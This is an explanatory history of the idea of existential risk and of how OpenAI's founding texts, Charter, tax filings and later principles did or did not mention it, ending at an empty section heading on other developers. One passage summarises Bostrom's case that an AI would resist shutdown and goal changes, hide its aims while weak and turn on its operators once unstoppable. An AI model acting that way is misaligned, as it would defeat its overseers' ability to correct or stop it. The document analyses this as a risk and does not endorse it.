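# How existential risk entered the mission statements of AI developers and the policies of governments

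## What existential risk means and where the idea came from

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The term comes from academic philosophy, where Nick Bostrom gave it its standard definition in 2002. For years afterwards, mostly a small group of philosophers and futurists used it. Between about 2010 and 2026, the idea spread, often under milder names, to the founding documents of companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), to open letters and summit declarations, and to law. Many of the later disputes about the idea stem from what philosophers included in the definition.

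### The definition

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). A harm is "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them, as genocide does to one people. An existential risk is terminal for everyone, because it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 Bostrom redefined it as a risk that threatens the "premature extinction" of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Adding the word "desirable" made the definition's value judgement explicit.

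Extinction risk is the risk that all humans die, as they might if a large enough asteroid hit the Earth. Existential risk is broader and includes some disasters that people survive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people born afterwards live badly. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, lists several attempts to define "global catastrophic risk", one of which sets the threshold at the deaths of about 10% of humanity. Laws and company policies set their own thresholds.

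Bostrom measured risk by the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics rules this out, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be certain then. In this sense, a person can call a technology an existential risk without thinking disaster is likely. Bostrom also argued that societies cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the first error. He expected markets to supply too little protection, because safety benefits everyone whether they pay or not. He wrote that respect for national sovereignty was no legitimate excuse for failing to act.

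### Forerunners

Novelists imagined the death of the last human long before scientists took the prospect seriously. Beard and Torres date wide scientific concern about human extinction to the years after 1945, when nuclear weapons became a plausible cause. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. It also set a pattern in which the people closest to a technology are the ones who warn about its dangers.

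Much of the later work rests on a moral comparison made by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and civilisation might then last for an immense time. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie surveyed the ways humanity might end and defended the "doomsday argument", which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If 60 to 100 billion people have lived so far, our place in the sequence is much less surprising if the final total is 200 billion than if it is 100 trillion. Researchers in the field took this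 argument seriously, though Beard and Torres remark that outsiders mostly have not.

Bostrom's contribution was to treat all these threats as one category, and to include in it cases where humanity survives but never achieves what it could have.

### The arithmetic of future lives

In 2013 Bostrom turned Parfit's comparison into a sum. He began with a scenario he considered conservative: humanity never leaves Earth, and a billion people live on it at any one time for another billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the steps, with an average life of a hundred years:

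- 10^9 people × 10^9 years = 10^18 years of life
- 10^18 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives
- one millionth of one percentage point = 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8
- 10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

So a reduction in risk far too small to measure would save, in expectation, a hundred million lives. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the figure falls to about 80, because almost all of the expected benefit is to future people.

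The calculation assumes that a life that may never begin counts for as much as a life in progress. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, accept this value judgement. Many others do not; the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The calculation also relies on a decision rule, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, even when the probability is one in a hundred million. Critics of that rule point to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises immense good or threatens immense suffering, and anyone following the rule must obey him despite being nearly sure that he is lying. Finally, the calculation makes two factual assumptions, that humanity would last the full billion years if it escaped the catastrophe and that somebody can actually achieve the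 reduction in risk.

Thorstad accepts the view of value but disputes the factual assumptions. Existential risk recurs, so if the chance of extinction is r in every century, humanity survives ten million centuries with probability (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that probability to reach even one in a hundred million, r must be as low as about two in a million. Yet many longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, put the risk in this century at 15 to 20%. Bostrom's tiny reduction would therefore require cutting the risk roughly a hundred-thousandfold and keeping it that low for a billion years. If people today can lower the risk only in their own century, and it is 20% in this century and every later one, humanity can expect about four more centuries. On Bostrom's population figures, a cut of one in a hundred million would then save about 50 lives in expectation.

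Longtermists answer with the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, the calculation again includes the long future and produces astronomical numbers. The argument therefore depends much more on a forecast about later centuries than on the multiplication.

There is also a simpler argument based only on people alive today. Taking one percentage point off the chance that all 8 billion of them will be killed saves 80 million lives in expectation. Someone who believes that AI has even a small chance of killing everybody within a few decades therefore has reason enough to worry without being a longtermist.

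### How AI came onto the list

Samuel Butler wrote about a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines as early as 1863, but the modern argument begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People often quote Good's remark that the first such machine would be the last invention anyone need make, but they tend to leave out his condition, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. They also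 tend to leave out his opening sentence, in which he claimed that human survival depended on building the machine early. An article in Gizmodo includes both.

The first organisation to work on the problem came from the same mixture of hope and worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 (Beard and Torres give 2005). He came from a community that looked forward to the "singularity", a moment when machine intelligence would transform human life, and he wanted to hasten it. His wish for such a machine led him to worry about how to make it friendly to people. In a 2000 *Wired* article, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued instead that humanity should give up the most dangerous lines of research. For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that would have meant giving up the future they hoped for, so they asked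 how to build the technology safely. AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI, took up their question more than Joy's proposal.

In 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked sudden extinction scenarios and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. He gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, converts the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked.

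Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed that illustration into a theory. He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system of any ability could have almost any final aim, however trivial. He then argued that staying switched on, keeping the aim unchanged and acquiring resources would be useful for almost any aim. A machine built to make paperclips would resist its operators for those reasons, without malice. Such a system might behave well while it was weak, because that served its aim, and resist only once nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". Because it is possible, reassuring tests of a weak system prove little about a strong one. The "control problem" is how to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend when they may get only one attempt. Bostrom thought that physical and technical restraints would work for a while at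 best, and that the builders would have to get the machine's motives right.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on how quickly AI improves and whether a single system takes the lead. If one system pulls far ahead within days, people may have only one chance to get it right. The argument is somewhat weaker if many systems improve over years, because people can then find and correct faults. Bostrom also proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. AI developers later used similar wording in their mission statements, although the phrase is so general that they could have got it elsewhere.

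Research on AI safety moved into mainstream computer science soon afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, described research problems about accidents in machine learning, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions did not mention vases. The paper's case for this research did not depend on superintelligence, so researchers could now work on safety without holding any view about existential risk.

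Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, wrote the best-known popular book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020). He defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and put the chance of one within the next hundred years at one in six. He considered AI that does not share human values the largest risk, at about one in ten, and put nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each. These estimates are Ord's considered judgements rather than the output of a statistical model. He proposed that humanity first reach "existential security", a state of low and stable risk, and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what it wants its future to be.

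### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves, which differ in values and methods as well as date. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its researchers combined total utilitarianism with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. They studied dangers one cause at a time, identifying what could trigger a disaster, tracing the chain of events that would lead to it, and looking for a way to break that chain.

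The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. It took shape after Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Early effective altruists focused mainly on global poverty and diseases such as malaria. They compared causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one was, and some concluded that the far future outweighed everything else, because most people who will ever live may live then. Nick Beckstead developed this position, longtermism, in his doctoral thesis. According to Beard and Torres, many in the movement favoured AI safety because few people worked on it and more work seemed likely to help, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. The movement also brought money and staff, and new centres opened at Cambridge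 in 2012 and Berkeley in 2016.

Researchers in the third wave doubt that disasters have single causes. They borrow from disaster studies the idea that a hazard does damage through the weaknesses of the society it strikes, so a small shock to a fragile system can do more harm than a large shock to a sturdy one. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline, over risks that are slow and hard to classify, such as soil loss and overfishing. On AI, this wave turned towards the effects that increasingly capable systems might have on society over the medium term, including through malicious use.

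Beard and Torres acknowledge that their scheme is a simplification. Many scholars moved between the waves without noticing any change of mind, and the later waves did not replace the earlier ones. Beard and Torres are also participants, and they place some of Torres's own work in the third wave. The dates are still useful because they show that DeepMind (2010) and OpenAI (2015) were both founded while the first two waves dominated the field. Evidence of which founders had read Bostrom has to come from their letters and testimony.

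### Whose potential?

In December 2021, two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre, argued in *Democratising Risk* that existing approaches to existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even add to the danger. In the 2024 version, they aim this criticism at what they call the techno-utopian approach, a blend of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. In 2013 Bostrom had tied humanity's potential to "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, just as it would if it died in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put those two futures in the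 same category.

Ord's wording leaves "potential" open, which seems to avoid choosing one view of a good future. Cremer and Kemp reply that this only hides the problem, because nobody can say what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. Yet Ord leaves that question to the Long Reflection, which is supposed to begin once the threats are under control. Their best example is AI, which Ord ranks as the largest risk. He recommends research into making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development. Readers who think a good future requires advanced AI will find this prudent, while those who disagree will see it as running the largest risk for the sake of a future that other people want. Cremer and Kemp also suspect that AI ranks so high partly because so little evidence constrains speculation about it, whereas there is data on climate change.

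They propose to fix this by separating the study of what could cause extinction or global catastrophe from the ethical question of which futures are worth having, and by letting a much wider public decide which risks to run.

Greaves does not discuss their paper, but her analysis bears on the remedy. She notes that "existential catastrophe" could be defined without reference to values if it meant only premature extinction. That definition would leave out permanent tyranny and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which are among the cases people most want to discuss. She also doubts that a neutral definition would settle much. People with different values now agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events count. Under a neutral definition, they would instead disagree about how bad those events are.

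Others accept that the field is unrepresentative but deny that this is a fault. They argue that people who care unusually strongly about the far future will naturally tend to work at the few institutions that study it, just as people who care about animals tend to work at animal charities, and that a vote among the living leaves out future generations. These arguments work better as a defence of a research field than of public policy, because once researchers advise governments on surveillance or on whether to build a machine, everyone else has a stake in their assumptions.

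The paper's reception became part of the dispute. Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication for fear of offending funders. Several people who made funding decisions replied in the comments that such criticism would not count against anyone. Other readers thought the paper attempted too much and relied more on assertion than argument. One objected to its tolerance of a future without industry, arguing that child mortality would probably return to near 50%.

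Cremer and Kemp's case is strongest against the half of the definition that concerns lost potential. They concede more about the other half, extinction, because they think many different theories of value give reasons to avoid it. Even on extinction, the philosophers' concept can differ from the ordinary one, which ministers presumably have in mind when they warn of existential risk from AI. Bostrom's definition concerns the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves allows that a world in which AI had replaced humanity need not be an existential catastrophe, provided that it contained enough beings with good lives.

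### A separate field: AI ethics

AI ethics, the field concerned with fairness, accountability, rights and the harms of systems already in use, has different origins. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1950 about what automatic machines would do to workers. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should never hand certain decisions to a computer, however capable it is. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum showed how unfairness can enter a system from society, from technical choices or from a mismatch between the system's design and its later use.

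The field took its present form in the 2010s, as courts, employers and the police began to rely on machine learning. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency first met in 2014 and had become a separate conference by 2018. In 2016 ProPublica reporters examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

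Work of this kind starts from an existing system and the people it has already harmed, whereas early work on existential risk relied on reasoning about machines that nobody had built. This difference in method partly explains why the two fields later quarrelled over what deserves attention. Both fields draw on Wiener, who warned in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. AI safety researchers have quoted him ever since.

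## OpenAI's mission statement, charter and principles, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit research laboratory in December 2015, the year after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Since then it has described its purpose in announcements, tax returns, a charter and a set of principles. The founders did not mention existential risk in their announcement. OpenAI's leaders wrote about it openly in 2023, and by 2026 they preferred the word "catastrophic". Over the same years they changed what they promised to do about the danger.

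### The founding announcement

OpenAI (2015) stated its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the announcement, thought AI might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task. They found it hard to fathom how much such AI could benefit society and "equally hard to imagine" how much it could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly. They did not go as far as warning of human extinction. They wanted to have a leading research institution ready when AI reached that level, and they wanted it to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

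The 2015 announcement on OpenAI's website today differs from the version first published. It now expresses the hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which reproduced the text on the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on large-scale risks from technology, has "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words. So somebody at OpenAI later removed "safely", the announcement's only reference to safety. The page still has its 2015 date and no note of the change. An editor may only have been tidying an awkward phrase, but the edit removed safety as a limit on how widely to share AI.

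The founders did not use the word "existential" in their announcement of OpenAI, but reporters did. Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) reminded its readers that Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, had described AI as arguably the "biggest existential threat to mankind". At least one of the people in charge therefore held a belief that the announcement gives no hint of. Mission texts are poor evidence of belief because several people with different views have to agree on the wording, and they write with recruits, donors and journalists in mind. These texts are more useful as a record of what an organisation was willing to have quoted back at it. The founders' private emails and court testimony are better evidence of what they thought.

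### The Charter and the pledge to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a page of principles for carrying out its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic", but one of its four headings is "Long-term safety". Under that heading, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

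OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The two sides would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

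When two laboratories are nearly level, each has a motive to cut its testing short, because a few months of extra checks could let the other get ahead. If the one slightly behind drops out, the leader has time for those checks and also gains the other's researchers. The pledge works only if the leader is careful, so OpenAI limited it to rivals that shared its values and took safety seriously.

OpenAI did not name anyone to judge whether a rival was value-aligned or how likely it was to succeed, so presumably OpenAI would judge both. The words "typical" and "might be" make the trigger an example rather than a rule. The pledge also did not cover the case in which OpenAI itself was ahead, when it could rush just as easily.

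Another problem with the number is that OpenAI tied it to one project's chance of success rather than the chance that any project succeeds. Suppose there is a 75% chance that someone builds AGI within two years, and three developers are equally likely to do it. Each then has a 25% chance, so the trigger is not met, although this is the sort of race OpenAI feared. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a protest against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes Altman's forecast that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. By December 2026 that was a little over two years away. Someone who accepts the forecast could believe that AGI is likely within the Charter's window and still deny that any single rival has met the condition.

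The Charter does not use the term "existential risk", but it arguably expresses the idea. The best evidence is the pledge, in which OpenAI offers to abandon its main project and help a competitor finish it. Companies do not normally make such offers. This one makes sense if the worst outcome of a careless race is far worse than losing, and if nobody can repair the damage afterwards. Bostrom had argued much the same about superintelligence. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity" and wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which implies that the whole species is at stake.

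However, the Charter does not describe any harm as permanent, and permanence separates an existential risk from a catastrophic one. A reader who expected AGI to cause a terrible but survivable accident could have agreed with every sentence. So could someone who mainly feared that one company would become too powerful, since the Charter also warns against using AGI to "unduly concentrate power". The Charter contains much of the argument about existential risk, including a race to build AGI and the precautions that must come first, but it does not state how large the loss could be. OpenAI stated this five years later, and readers who find extinction in the Charter are probably reading it with the later texts in mind.

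### 2023: the word appears

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious. OpenAI wrote that it would be delighted if they were right, but would "operate as if these risks are existential". This wording commits the company to a way of behaving, so even people who think the danger unlikely could accept it. Bostrom's definition is also compatible with that doubt.

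Other parts of the post are close to the philosophers' vocabulary. OpenAI wanted AGI to help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe", an aim that fits Bostrom's idea of humanity's potential better than it fits most corporate missions. It hoped to reduce "one shot to get it right" scenarios by releasing weaker systems first and learning from them. It also listed three features of its own structure that were meant to keep its incentives in line with a good outcome:

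- the Charter's clause on assisting other organisations "instead of racing with them"
- a cap on investors' returns, so that the company would not be tempted to deploy something "potentially catastrophically dangerous"
- a non-profit parent that could override commercial interests and cancel obligations to shareholders if safety required it

The strongest link between the pledge and existential risk is that OpenAI cites the clause in the same document in which it promises to treat the risks as existential. But that document is from 2023, and OpenAI was interpreting a sentence written in 2018.

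Altman, Brockman and Sutskever used the term again in May, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that "given the possibility of existential risk", the world could not simply react to problems. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by limiting how fast AI's abilities grow each year. They also wanted an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect and audit projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It should focus on "reducing existential risk" and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

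The three men used the concept to define what the strictest rules should cover. They thought that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies and that society's likely responses seemed adequate. They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build less capable models without licences or audits, and argued that applying similar standards to such models would "water down" the focus on superintelligence. Whatever its merits, this argument would also have exempted the products OpenAI was then selling from the strictest rules. They said they would still build superintelligence because they expected enormous benefits and thought that stopping everyone else would take something like global surveillance, which might not work.

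OpenAI made its bluntest statement on 5 July, when Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The two outcomes match the two halves of Bostrom's definition, since a disempowered humanity might survive and still lose its future. Sutskever and Leike wrote that they had no way to steer or control a superintelligent system, because existing methods relied on human supervision and people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. They announced a new team that aimed to solve the problem within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use many copies of it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

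This post is better evidence of belief than the earlier texts because it includes a budget and a deadline. It is also a recruitment notice, and a problem that threatens the species is likely to attract applicants, but that doesn't rule out sincere belief.

By early 2025, OpenAI's account of its safety work no longer mentioned existential risk explicitly. *How we think about safety and alignment* is undated, but a blogger commented on it on 5 March 2025 (Reece, 2025). It describes risks that range from harm to one person, through "painful setbacks for humanity", to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". The scale resembles Bostrom's of 2002, and its last item is an existential risk, though OpenAI does not use the term. The Charter also expresses the idea without the term, but less clearly, because it does not state that the loss would be permanent.

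### The tax returns and the loss of "safely"

American charities briefly describe their mission on Form 990, the annual return they file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and compares them year by year. Willison points out that these descriptions have some legal weight, because the IRS can use them to check whether a charity is keeping to its purpose.

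OpenAI's first tax return, for 2016, repeats the goal from the founding announcement and adds that OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology". In it, OpenAI also promised to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", a commitment it removed in 2018. In the return for 2021, "digital intelligence" became "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and OpenAI now aimed to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself rather than help the world build it. OpenAI did not add the word "safely" until 2022, when its mission became to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". The return for 2023, which Altman signed on 13 November 2024, has the same text.

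OpenAI's next return, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, reduces the mission to one sentence, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, so OpenAI dropped "safely" and "safe AI technology" during the twelve months between the two signatures.

OpenAI's 2024 return dropped both the word "safely" and any mention of safety from the mission statement. Every earlier return had mentioned safety in some form, but "safely" appeared in only two of the nine returns, those for 2022 and 2023. Press accounts simplified this change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, which the yearly texts printed in the same article contradict. Those texts also show six versions of the statement, which makes five changes.

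The new sentence repeats the mission sentence of the 2018 Charter almost word for word. In the Charter, OpenAI immediately followed it with a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", but on the tax form it stands alone. When OpenAI announced its restructuring, Gioino quotes it as saying that it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve that mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". It also said that the old and new wording served the same goal. On this account, safety is a means to the mission and does not need to be part of it.

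Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of non-profits at Tufts University, took a much darker view of the deletion. He argued in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products. "Explicitly" is too strong, because in the same return's description of the year's work, OpenAI still refers to building AI "that safely benefits humanity" and reports setting up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. A company that wanted to renounce safety would be unlikely to have left those passages in. Ebrahim's argument is better supported by the other deletion, of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", because OpenAI's new structure had made that phrase hard to defend.

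OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 that capped investors' returns. By late 2024 it was raising money on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless OpenAI removed the caps and became a more conventional company. In October 2025 it reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and held about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, which must weigh society's interests as well as its shareholders'. Microsoft held about 27%. Altman signed the shortened mission statement three weeks later.

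The agreement contains more about safety than the tax form did. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a product it considers too risky. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the financial consequences. The Foundation appoints all of those directors, so Ebrahim's remark that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control confuses ownership with control. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

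The wording of the mission matters more under this arrangement. If directors must decide safety questions by the mission alone, and the mission does not mention safety, they have to work out for themselves how much safety it requires. Ebrahim doubts that anyone could hold them to account for a duty the mission does not state. He also points out that all but one of the Foundation's directors sat on the company's board when he wrote, so they were largely overseeing themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year, counts two independent directors out of eleven after the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation still gives its mission in the short form.

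The restructuring removed one of the three safeguards that OpenAI listed in February 2023, the cap on returns. The other two, the non-profit parent and the pledge, remained, though the parent now held a minority stake.

### The 2026 principles

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of how it meant to pursue its mission. It lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety, which had its own heading in the Charter, is now spread across several of them. The term AGI appears twice, including once in the mission sentence, compared with a dozen times in the Charter, which is about half as long. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI cared less about AGI than before. That may be so, but Altman also writes of "superintelligence"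 and "truly general AI", so part of the change is in vocabulary.

Altman's main fear in this text is concentrated power. He wants a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way, rather than one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. In discussing empowerment, he includes preventing "catastrophic harm" among OpenAI's responsibilities, along with minimising "local harms" and avoiding "corrosive societal effects". His examples of new risks are a model that makes it easier to create a pathogen and models that are good at hacking. Both involve people misusing AI, whereas the Charter warned that developers might run out of time to make the system itself safe. Altman also addresses that concern, writing that OpenAI must "continue to do great work on technical alignment".

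The pledge to stop and assist is missing. The closest equivalent is a sentence in which Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that they have solved serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is weaker than the Charter because it is an expectation rather than a commitment, and Altman does not say what would trigger it. But it goes further in one respect, since it could apply when OpenAI is ahead and has the most to lose from a pause, whereas the Charter's pledge applied only when OpenAI was behind.

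Altman gave no reason for leaving the pledge out. Desmarais sets the omission beside OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic, which investors then valued about as highly, and a company in that position has obvious reasons not to promise to help its competitor. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI had changed its view of AGI. In the 2025 safety text, the company wrote that it used to see AGI as a single moment when AI would suddenly change the world, and now saw it as one point in a series of ever more useful systems. A promise to step aside when a rival gets close to AGI makes little sense if there is no such moment. But this change of view cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum" in February 2023, in a post that also cited the pledge with approval.

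In the same document, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the Charter or compare the two texts. OpenAI's website still has the full text of the Charter, including the pledge, and introduces it in the present tense as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". The pledge has not been quietly edited as the founding announcement was, since the copy in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the same wording. Yet when OpenAI (2026) set out its public policy agenda in June, it named the five new principles as its guide. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to the pledge can still quote it, but the current principles do not repeat it, and it would be unwise to expect the company to act on it.

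### From "existential" to "catastrophic"

The table lists the texts chronologically, with each tax return under the year it covers. The word counts include related forms such as "safely", "safety" and "catastrophically", and for the tax returns they cover only the mission line.

| Date | Document | Key phrase | Existential | Extinction | Catastrophic | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Announcement, as first published | "as is possible safely" | No | No | No | Yes |
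| December 2015 | Announcement, as it now stands | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" | No | No | No | No |
| 2016 to 2020 | Tax returns | "help the world build safe AI technology" | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2018 | Charter | "stop competing with and start assisting" | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2021 | Tax return | "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2022 and 2023 | Tax returns | "safely benefits humanity" | No | No | No | Yes |
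| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | "operate as if these risks are existential" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | "reducing existential risk" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| July 2023 | *Introducing Superalignment* | "disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2024 (signed November 2025) | Tax return | "benefits all of humanity" | No | No | No | No |
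| By March 2025 | *How we think about safety and alignment* | "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" | No | No | No | Yes |
| April 2026 | *Our principles* | "catastrophic harm" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| June 2026 | *Built for broad benefit* | "reduce catastrophic risk" | No | No | Yes | Yes |

"Existential" and "extinction" occur only in the three posts from 2023, all published within five months. This count depends on which documents are included, and the tax returns were never likely to contain either word. But the wording also changed between two similar proposals for an international body. In May 2023 Altman and his colleagues wanted an international authority that would focus on "reducing existential risk". In June 2026 *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan that Altman wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation to coordinate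 the leading developers and "reduce catastrophic risk". Altman and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" in such a body, so they evidently regarded it as the same proposal.

The milder adjective "catastrophic" does not necessarily mean a milder worry, since it can include extinction. It may also be easier to use with governments that are impatient with philosophical arguments. Altman argued before the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the word is also less precise. An agency set up to prevent catastrophes might reasonably spend most of its time on cyberattacks, whereas preventing extinction would be a narrow task.

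The latest of these texts again comes close to the lost-potential half of Bostrom's definition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman gave humanity's control over its own future as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders that control, and thought every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

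In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI proposed to end a dangerous race by dropping out of it. Altman and Brockman now want shared limits instead, so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing the next capability threshold. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. The Charter did not specify enforcement either, but it did include a numerical condition for when OpenAI would drop out.

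## Founding purposes and safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

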